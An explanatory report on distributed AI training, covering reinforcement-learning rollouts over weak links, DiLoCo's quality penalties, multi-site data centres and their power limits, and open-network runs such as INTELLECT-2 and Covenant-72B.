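After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Writing answers and updating the model are separate jobs, and only updating needs a tightly connected cluster. The machines that write answers don't need to communicate with one another, and they need much less memory. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weights take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while training with AdamW needs nearly 400 gigabytes just to store three numbers for each parameter.

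These machines send back only text, scores and a small amount of bookkeeping data. At 4 bytes a token, 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each come to about 160 megabytes. Much more data goes to the machines, because each one needs the new weights after an update. They therefore keep generating answers with a slightly outdated model while the next version is being sent. This works if the delay is short. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO-2* that an 8-billion-parameter model trained stably on answers up to six updates old, but training broke down at eleven.

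Reinforcement learning also changes the weights so slightly that most of them needn't be sent after each update. A typical update moves a weight by about 0.000001. In the 16-bit format commonly used by the machines that generate answers, a weight near 0.01 can only take values about 0.00006 apart, so roughly one update in 60 changes the stored number. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, where small changes add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, measured changes in 1% to 3% of weights per update across several models. Sending only those weights cut the traffic for an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of 79, and training across up to four regions came within 9% of the speed of a single data centre. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) applies the same idea to a 30-billion-parameter model and estimates that an update would take about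 8 minutes on a 100-megabit link, compared with almost two and a half hours using a conventional method.

### INTELLECT-2 and its successors

Prime Intellect tried this with outside contributors in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and let anyone with suitable hardware generate answers. The company updated the model on a central cluster it trusted. Song and colleagues say that contributors' machines also did the training, but the INTELLECT-2 report contradicts this. Each round used 16 answers to each of 256 problems. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, but the training cluster was seldom idle because contributors' machines generated answers with weights at least two rounds old.

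Strangers might return junk or use a model that needs less compute, so every answer came with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Trusted machines recomputed a random sample of the fingerprints, which is up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, and the network expelled anyone whose work failed the check.

The answering nodes used between 4 and 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster. One reason is that the system discarded any problem whose 16 answers all got the same score, because identical scores don't show what to improve, and the nodes then had to generate more answers. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise as problems get harder and good answers become rarer.

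The resulting model was barely better than the one they started with:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is less than one extra problem solved. The model also didn't learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was a second aim of the training. Jaghouar and colleagues concede that QwQ-32B was hard to improve by much because it had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. The run showed that the network worked, but it's weak evidence that such a network can improve a strong model.

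Later runs suggest that the problem was the starting model rather than the distance. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated answers and sent them over ordinary internet connections to one data-centre chip, which updated the model. The 8.3-billion-parameter model's score on questions about biomedical papers rose from 29% to 63%. The Macs received only the weights that had changed, using a method from *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). However, a small model learning one narrow task has far more room to improve than a larger model learning broader ones.

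A single company, Cursor, carried out a much larger run in 2026. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the answers and downloaded each update, a few gigabytes in size, from ordinary cloud storage, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. Open networks don't appear to have published a reinforcement-learning run larger than INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, which has over 100 billion parameters, in a centralised setting.

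### What a count of pre-training compute leaves out

The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens covers only pre-training, so a regulator who relied on it would miss the reinforcement-learning stage. Adding only the compute used to update the model would still leave out about four-fifths of that stage's compute in a run like INTELLECT-2. Even a full FLOP count understates the hardware involved. Epoch AI points out that memory speed limits how fast a model generates answers, so this step takes more chip-hours than its share of the FLOP suggests.

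Generating answers for training is the easiest part to spread out. It is much the same work as answering customers, and the machines that do it don't have to be in the same place or belong to the same owner. Updating a very large model still takes a proper cluster, though that cluster can be smaller than one that also generates the answers.

The company that does this later training may not be the one that did the pre-training. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and raised its score on Cursor's own coding benchmark from 36.0 to 61.3 with further pre-training on code followed by reinforcement learning. A threshold on pre-training compute can identify the developer of a base model like Kimi K2.5, but a company that later improves the model this much could stay well below the threshold.

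## How much quality is lost by training far apart?

Synchronising replicas only every 30 or 500 steps changes how the model's weights are updated, so the finished model may be worse than one trained the ordinary way, even if the network works perfectly. Researchers measure the difference by training the same model on the same amount of text with each method, then comparing the loss on text that was not used in either run. A loss of 2.09 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 8, because e^2.09 ≈ 8. The replicas can be in the same building for this test, since the distance between them does not affect quality if they synchronise in the same way.

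### The penalty for eight replicas

In the first DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues reported that eight replicas of a small model did as well as fully synchronised training, even with 500 steps between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, examined how this comparison changes with model size. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The DiLoCo runs had 1, 2, 4 or 8 replicas, which split each batch and synchronised every 30 steps. The researchers searched for the best learning rates and batch size for every combination, so neither method had to use settings that suited the other. They then trained 4- and 10-billion-parameter models using settings predicted from the smaller ones.

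The table gives the loss for data parallelism and DiLoCo's difference from it. A plus sign means DiLoCo was worse.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
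| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

Using more replicas makes the model worse, but the penalty shrinks as the model grows. DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, yet it trains a better model than data parallelism does, because the occasional outer step with momentum helps training by itself. A company with one data centre could use that step too. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with eight replicas produces a model 1.5% worse than this stronger single-replica baseline, compared with 1.1% worse than data parallelism.

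It is less clear that the penalty keeps shrinking. Extending the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models suggests that four replicas should overtake data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters. In the actual runs, four replicas still had a loss about 0.3% higher at both 4 and 10 billion, almost the same gap as at 2.4 billion. The predicted training settings may explain this. For the 10-billion-parameter model with one replica, two ways of predicting the settings gave losses of 2.103 and 2.086, a difference of 0.8%, which is larger than the 0.3% gap.

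### What the penalty costs in compute

A gap of 1% sounds trivial, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the data-parallel runs of Charles and colleagues,

loss ∝ parameters^(−0.095)

The number of tokens grew in step with the model, so compute grew with the square of the parameters, and

loss ∝ compute^(−0.048)

A developer therefore needs about 23% more compute to lower the loss by 1%. By this conversion, going from one replica to eight is like cutting compute by a factor of 1.6 for the 335-million-parameter model and 1.35 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI estimates a factor of 1.5 from the same data.

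Epoch AI then extrapolates, in a calculation it calls naive. If every eightfold increase in replicas costs another factor of 1.5, then for R replicas

compute penalty = 1.5^(log₈ R)

A network with 64 replicas would need 2.25 times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. The multiple rises to 3.4 with 512 replicas and about 6 with 10,000.

The data stop at eight replicas, so the last figure is an extrapolation of more than a thousandfold. The calculation also assumes that each eightfold increase in replicas carries the same proportional penalty, as a simple power law implies. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for predicting the loss of their 2.4-billion-parameter models from the smaller ones, and the power law had the largest error. Under the best of the four, the penalty grows exponentially with the number of replicas, which would make 10,000 unworkable.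 They left finding the right formula as an open problem. Dividing a batch of 2 million tokens among 10,000 replicas would also leave each with only about 200 tokens per step, so such a network would have to use far larger batches than any in the study.

### Beyond eight replicas

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 replicas, but only with small models. They also tested a new outer step, IsoLoCo. It splits each averaged matrix of parameter changes into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few strong directions can't dominate the update. The table shows how much higher each method's loss was than data parallelism's.

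| Replicas | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | 4.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | −0.2% |
| 32 | 6.8% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 128 | 16.5% | 9.7% | not run | not run |

For ordinary DiLoCo, going from 8 replicas to 64 reduces quality several times as much as going from 1 to 8. With 64 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model ended at a loss of 2.863, hardly better than the 2.881 that data parallelism reached with the 178-million-parameter model. The larger model used about eight times as much compute, so DiLoCo needed roughly 7 times as much compute as data parallelism would have needed for the same loss. Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 2.25.

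IsoLoCo lowers the penalty at 64 replicas to about 2, or about 3 if the single data centre also uses IsoLoCo's outer step. So the rule is far too optimistic for small models with plain averaging, but fairly accurate with a better way of combining the replicas. The trend with size is encouraging, but these models are hundreds of times smaller than frontier models, and nobody has published the same comparison for a large model.

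Some penalty is probably unavoidable when many replicas share a batch of fixed size. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified version of DiLoCo that uses plain gradient descent for both the inner and outer steps. With the same total batch size, several replicas produce noisier updates than one. If the batch size per replica is fixed instead, adding replicas always helps in that model, but every step uses more data.

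Long gaps between synchronisations also reduce quality, though studies disagree about how much. Horoi and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas and found that synchronising every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised DiLoCo's loss by 2%. Charles and colleagues tried gaps of up to 300 steps and found that larger models tolerated them better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite trend. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity (e^loss, so lower is better) of 17.53 with data parallelism, 18.65 with synchronisation every 100 steps, 22.67 with every 500, and 28.17 with every 1,000.

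Those runs were short, at 10 billion tokens or about 19,000 steps, so the replicas in the last case synchronised only 19 times. The researchers also kept the outer learning rate fixed, whereas Charles and colleagues adjusted it and found that longer gaps between synchronisations need a higher rate. Both choices probably contributed a lot to the bad scores.

### Methods that avoid waiting

Several methods from 2026 let the replicas keep training during synchronisation. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the shared model and trains them in turn, so the replicas can work on one while updates to the other are in transit. With 500 million parameters and four replicas, its loss was 0.11% higher than with data parallelism. Training was 1.9 times as fast as with ordinary DiLoCo on a link of half a gigabit per second, but only 7% faster at 5 gigabits per second.

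In a smaller test with 134 million parameters and 16 replicas, LACCO's loss was 7.4% higher than data parallelism's, and ordinary DiLoCo's was 7.0% higher. So most of the harm came from the number of replicas, and avoiding the wait added little. But the way a method avoids the wait matters a great deal. Eager DiLoCo, an earlier method in which each replica applies a slightly different update, was 17% worse than data parallelism in the same test.

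Gossip methods also avoid synchronising all the sites at once. Each site averages its parameters with one randomly chosen partner at a time, and information spreads through the network over many rounds. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* compares several such schemes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with eight machines that synchronise every 100 steps. After 30 billion tokens, perplexity was 14.85 for data parallelism and 15.52 for DiLoCo, a loss gap of 1.6%, close to what Charles and colleagues found at a similar size. Pairwise gossip alone reached 15.83, and a version that averages over all the machines in the background, without stopping them, reached 15.91.

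The background version is much faster than DiLoCo but slightly lower in quality. In the researchers' simulation of a 200-megabit link, training on a trillion tokens takes 16 weeks with the background version and 29 with DiLoCo. Pairwise gossip works less well as machines are added. With 16, its perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 22.24, compared with 19.99 for DiLoCo and 17.22 for data parallelism.

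Training on machines of very unequal speed is harder still, because a slow machine sends updates computed from an old version of the model. In a test in *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026), the fastest of five machines supplied 58% of all updates, while those from the two slowest arrived about 14 and 16 updates late. The HeLoCo method compares each part of a late update with the direction in which the shared model has been moving, and weakens the parts that point the other way. This lowered the final loss from 7.89 to 7.35. But at a loss of 7.35, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,600, so the models had barely learned anything. The experiment shows that late updates do damage and that correcting them helps, but it can't show how good a useful model trained this way would be.

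### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google ran much larger tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, a method in which each replica, or learner, trains at its own pace. With eight learners, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports benchmark scores close to those of data parallelism for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Two mixture-of-experts models, with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters, gave similar results.

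The team also trained the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens while simulating the hardware failures the method is meant to survive. They compared the method with elastic data parallelism, which can drop a group of chips after a failure and continue with the rest, but has to pause everything to do so. "Useful time" below is the share of the cluster's time spent on training steps.

| Method and simulated cluster | Useful time | Average text score | Average vision score |
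|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic data parallelism, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic data parallelism, 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The 1.2 million chips were simulated, and the real training runs used on the order of a thousand. Each time a simulated chip failed, the team removed the matching share of data from the real run; the simulator also set how long each failure lasted. The scores therefore come from real models, but the percentages of useful time come from the simulation, for which the team arbitrarily chose a failure rate of once per chip per year.

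If that rate is realistic, useful time rises from 58% to 88% and a run finishes in about two-thirds of the time, which would offset a 1.5-fold compute penalty. For a cluster of 150,000 chips, useful time rises only from 88% to 98%, a gain of about 11%.

Two other experiments used uneven or changing hardware. In the first, eight learners ran on two different kinds of Google's TPU chips, and the slowest was 18% behind the fastest before the team added further random variation. When every learner had to wait for the others, the cluster did useful work 84% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo raised this to 100%, and the model scored about the same. In the second, the team quadrupled the number of learners for part of the run, as a company might when chips are idle at night. The extra learners cut training time by 38% with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 20% for data parallelism given the same extra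 chips.

### Why the two sets of results look different

Charles and colleagues measured a penalty for eight replicas. The Decoupled DiLoCo team, which includes several of the same people, found almost none, probably mainly because benchmark averages are too coarse to show such a penalty. In the team's own results, training a 2-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text raised its average text score by 6.7 points, from 55.1 to 61.8, and another fivefold increase in text added 2.7 points. At those rates, losing a factor of 1.5 in compute would lower the score by roughly 1 point.

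Chance can easily hide a 1-point difference in benchmark scores. The team trained three 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they divided the parameters into fragments for sending, and their text scores were 54.4, 55.3 and 55.4. Scores varied even more after further training for chat and reasoning. The two Decoupled DiLoCo models got 35.4 and 28.7 on a mathematics test, compared with 23.8 for the data-parallel one, but were about 3 points behind on a test of knowledge. Near-equal benchmark scores rule out a large penalty at eight replicas, but not a factor of 1.5 or the smaller factor of 1.35 that the loss figures imply at 2.4 billion parameters.

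The amount of training text may also matter. Decoupled DiLoCo was 0.7 points behind data parallelism on text after 26 billion tokens and 0.4 points ahead after 1.3 trillion, which the team takes as a sign that the method improves with longer training. But both differences are within the noise, and Charles and colleagues, using up to four replicas, found that the comparison changed little when they trained for 16 times as long.

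Results also depend on how well researchers tune the method. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo team, the version in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) already did worse than data parallelism in pre-training. With 16 learners, the team's own method scored several points lower on vision tests with plain averaging than when it averaged lengths and directions separately. Even with separate averaging, 16 learners did slightly worse than 8.

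None of these experiments tests a large model with many replicas. Such a test could, for example, train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with 8, 64 and 512 replicas, tuning each case separately and using the best available method to combine the replicas. It would also need several data-parallel runs of different sizes for comparison, so that any gap in loss could be expressed as an amount of compute. At the H100 speed used earlier, each run would take about 4,200 chip-hours. Holding 512 replicas at once would take the memory of about 770 H100s, which most universities could not obtain but a large AI company could easily provide.

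## Why do AI companies train across several data centres?

AI companies may train across several data centres when one site can't provide enough electricity, cooling or space, or when local opposition stops a large site from growing. A company that can fit all its chips on one site normally does so, because training across distant sites takes extra engineering and may produce a slightly worse model.

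### What limits a single site

Electricity is usually the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) projects that the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power station in the United States can produce. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests for a grid connection of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months. A company can avoid this wait by generating its own power, as xAI did at first in Memphis, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than a gigawatt off the grid.

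Utilities also worry about who pays if demand for AI falls. If a utility builds lines and substations for one enormous customer that then goes bankrupt, it may struggle to find another. Several smaller connections in different regions would probably be easier to resell. Large training runs can also strain the grid because their chips tend to compute and idle at the same time, which makes power use swing by hundreds of megawatts. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes three ways to smooth these swings: running extra computations during lulls, having the chips limit their own power, and storing energy on site.

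Cooling and space are harder to provide because the chips need to be close together. Microsoft builds its newest AI data centres with two floors to shorten the cables, and each rack of chips draws about 140 kilowatts. Removing the heat takes a very large chiller plant. Water is less of a constraint at these sites because the cooling liquid circulates in a closed loop, and the first fill for the Atlanta site took as much water as 20 homes use in a year.

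Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026), and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that opponents blocked 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. That count leaves out delayed projects, so the lower figure doesn't show that opposition has eased.

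Spreading training across several sites only partly solves this problem. Observer points out that a small data centre rarely drains an aquifer or draws a crowd to a public hearing, but the sites that companies link for training are large, and each needs its own permits.

### A design for 10 gigawatts

Epoch AI worked out what a 10-gigawatt training run would look like if no single location could power it. The design uses the spare capacity of 23 gas power stations in the eastern half of the United States, with about 300 to 800 megawatts each. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable would connect data centres beside each station. The power stations are stand-ins for places with electricity to spare, and Epoch AI doubts that these ones would be available.

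The cluster would hold about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days it could carry out 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute of the largest training run when Epoch AI was writing. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The sites use ordinary data parallelism and combine their gradients at every step. How fast they must do this depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain point they hardly improve the gradient and waste computing. Epoch AI puts that point at 1.1 billion tokens for this run, which gives 1.8 million updates:

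time per update = 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

To keep the delay below 5%, the sites have to finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second. Partial sums of the gradient travel around the ring in both directions until every site has the total, so each link carries roughly one gradient's worth of data each way, however many sites there are. With 16 bits per number and links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second,

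exchange time = 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 24 milliseconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

The 24 milliseconds are the time light needs to travel 4,800 kilometres through glass. Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but the network costs little compared with everything else:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $290 million |
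| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Racks of AI chips | $150 billion |

The network therefore adds less than 1% to the cost of construction. This estimate is probably too low, because the listed costs don't include transceivers, which convert signals between electricity and light. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers if each channel carried 800 gigabits per second. Even at $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, or 4% of construction, so the network would still be a small share of the cost.

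The batch size is a less certain assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs, and it is about 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. If the largest useful batch were only 110 million tokens, each update would take about half a second, and 5% of that is 24 milliseconds. Light would take all of that time to travel between the sites, so extra bandwidth would not help. The sites would have to keep computing during the exchange or accept a longer delay.

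Epoch AI concludes that training across several sites is feasible, but expects companies to build larger single sites first. Long links between sites add a point of failure and require permits in many states. A single campus is also less risky if training methods change, since any method that works well across distant sites will work well on one, while the reverse may not be true. Epoch AI expects companies to link sites only when they have no other option, most likely for clusters above 10 gigawatts, with each site using between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

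### What companies have disclosed

Companies were already dividing training runs between sites before anyone had a 10-gigawatt cluster, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI reports that Google trained the later Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several nearby buildings. From the likely size of the run, it estimates that Google used two to four buildings, drawing around 40 megawatts in total. One large site could have supplied that much power, so Google may simply have used chips where it already had them.

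Nvidia tested a much longer connection in May 2025, training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The company also supplies software for such runs, including a feature that it says takes connection speeds into account when dividing the work.

Microsoft has announced the most ambitious permanent link, a dedicated fibre network between two sites called Fairwater. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the sites can work on one training job. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft says it built the second site so far from the first because of land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that companies need to train across multiple regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". That remark is hard to reconcile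 with GPT-4.5, which was trained across multiple sites, unless those sites were close together.

Microsoft made the announcement in November 2025, but the Wisconsin site didn't officially open until June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). Neither of Microsoft's articles names a model that the two sites trained together, so they are better evidence of the company's aims than of what it has done.

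Meta gives a fuller account of a frontier run, which took place on one site. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster in New Albany, Ohio, that trained the company's Muse Wonder models. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, joined into a single machine by miles of fibre. Meta plans to expand it to about a million chips. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* explains that a separate layer of the network connects the buildings.

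Meta's figures also limit how much time sites could save by training more independently so that hardware failures disrupt them less. The Muse Wonder runs were interrupted once every 47,000 chip-hours, which would be once every 19 minutes on 150,000 chips. Google's simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo used a failure rate about five times as high, at one failure per chip per year. Meta's cluster still spent more than 85% of its time on useful work during pre-training, so tolerating failures better could recover at most about 15% of its time.

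So far, companies are behaving much as Epoch AI expected. The largest sites have reached about a gigawatt, and OpenAI has announced plans for another 3 gigawatts in Georgia and 8 in Ohio. Suppliers, meanwhile, are preparing to link separate sites. In November 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware) described a new class of "scale-across" networks, which extend fast connections between buildings, campuses or regions. Google's version, Virgo, treats a whole campus as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical equipment for links between distant clusters.

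### Faster links or fewer exchanges

A company can buy links fast enough for the sites to exchange gradients at every step, as in Epoch AI's design. In July 2026 DriveNets (2026), an Israeli networking company, announced that it had joined two clusters 52 miles (84 kilometres) apart for the data-centre operator WhiteFiber. It reported a bandwidth of 111.2 terabits per second and a delay of 0.9 milliseconds. If that delay is for a round trip, it is close to the physical minimum, since light takes about 0.84 milliseconds to travel that distance through fibre and back.

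At that bandwidth, a 16-bit gradient for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about a tenth of a second to send. But the performance test compared racks within one site with a pair of racks at different sites, so it doesn't show how well thousands of chips would train together across the link. Tom's Hardware notes that congestion, lost data and waiting can all slow a linked cluster, so two clusters with a fast connection don't necessarily behave like one.

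The alternative is to synchronise rarely, with a method such as DiLoCo, and use a much slower link. Google did this when it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. According to Douillard, the run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation. Existing internet connections between data centres can often provide the bandwidth that the run needed.

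Core Automation reported a run over a far greater distance in November 2026. It trained a model of about 32 billion parameters on clusters 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart, connected by a 25-gigabit-per-second link. Sending a full 16-bit gradient over that link would take about 20 seconds. That would slow training severely if it happened at every step, but it matters little if the clusters exchange data only every several minutes. Light takes about 70 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, and this delay also matters little when exchanges are rare.

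Synchronising less often saves money on the network but may waste computing. Epoch AI's rough rule implies that training with 23 replicas takes about 1.8 times as much computing, though this estimate may be far too high for a model with 72 trillion parameters. Even so, the chips and buildings in the 10-gigawatt design cost $240 billion, while the network would cost about $4 billion, including transceivers. Fast links are therefore the better buy if synchronising less often would waste more than about 2% of the computing.

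Infrequent synchronisation makes more sense for a company that already has clusters on different continents, rents its chips, or can't wait for new fibre. A company could also combine the two approaches, with nearby buildings exchanging gradients at every step and distant regions synchronising every few minutes.

### What remains visible

Linked data centres are still large. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design has about 307 megawatts, roughly as much as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. Epoch AI's analysts find sites harder to spot when they are below about a third of that size. On 18 November 2026, the analysts were tracking 76 large AI sites in operation and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

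New fibre is easy to spot too. In Epoch AI's design, crews would dig along major highways for thousands of kilometres, with permits from several states. But companies can sometimes use existing cable. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre to its network in a year, partly by repurposing cable it had acquired years earlier. Companies that synchronise their sites rarely may need no new cable. Even when cable is visible, observers can't tell from it whether the sites it connects are training the same model, so anyone monitoring them would need information from the company.

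In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking much smaller sites, existing facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts, to answer customers' requests rather than to train models. Separate sites can do this without fast links between them. They could also generate answers for reinforcement learning. For pre-training, Epoch AI sees little benefit in spreading a run over a thousand or more very small data centres, "except perhaps for concealing them".

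## How large are the models trained over the internet, and could they catch up?

Open networks have so far trained much smaller models than the big AI companies have. The largest model a network has finished, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the leading companies' largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models from open networks. A company can buy more chips when it needs them, but an open network has to attract people who own chips, so whether these networks can catch up depends on money as well as engineering.

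### The main runs

The table lists the main attempts to pre-train a language model on an open network. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s | 32.7% on MMLU |
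| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 nodes on average, each with at least eight B200s; anyone could join | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus 44 of the company's own, with one chip each | Loss close to that of a central run |
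| CrowdGPT (December 2026) | 0.66 billion | None yet | None yet | Volunteers' own machines | Untrained |

INTELLECT-1 seems to have lost little performance by being trained over the internet. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1. It was trained on Psyche, a network that Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes as a way to train on underused hardware, with a blockchain to coordinate the machines. The machines exchange data at every step, but they send only the larger changes and save up the smaller ones. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first Consilience run on seven benchmarks, and it averaged 49.0%, while INTELLECT-1 averaged 57.7% with about a fifth of the compute. The scores alone don't show whether the training method,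 the data or the choice of checkpoint caused the difference.

The newest project, CrowdGPT, has hardly begun. Its model, *Crowd-v1*, was released with random weights and can't write coherent text until volunteers train it.

### Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI began its run on 12 September 2025, according to its *Checkpoint-One*, and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. Each node trained its replica for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates with the others using SparseLoCo. The organisers capped each round at 20 contributing nodes, and the average was 16.9. At least 70 different IDs contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as the minimum number of participants because an ID can change hands, although one owner could also hold several.

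Strangers might send useless or harmful updates, so the network scored them with a system called Gauntlet:

1. A validator runs quick checks on every node's update, for example to see whether the node is in step with the shared model.
2. For some of the nodes, it measures the model's loss on a little text before and after applying the update.
3. It repeats the measurement on text from the node's own assigned data. An update that helps more on other text suggests that the node copied someone else's work, and the node gets a negative score.
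4. It ranks the nodes over many rounds, and the best-ranked ones contribute to the shared model and earn cryptocurrency.

The network also rescales unusually large updates so that no single node can dominate the average. About 24 nodes submitted updates in a typical round, so spare nodes could usually replace any that dropped out. But fewer took part than the organisers had planned, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target of about 1.1 trillion tokens.

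The finished model is roughly as good as two older models from conventional clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, and LLM360's K2:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
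| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

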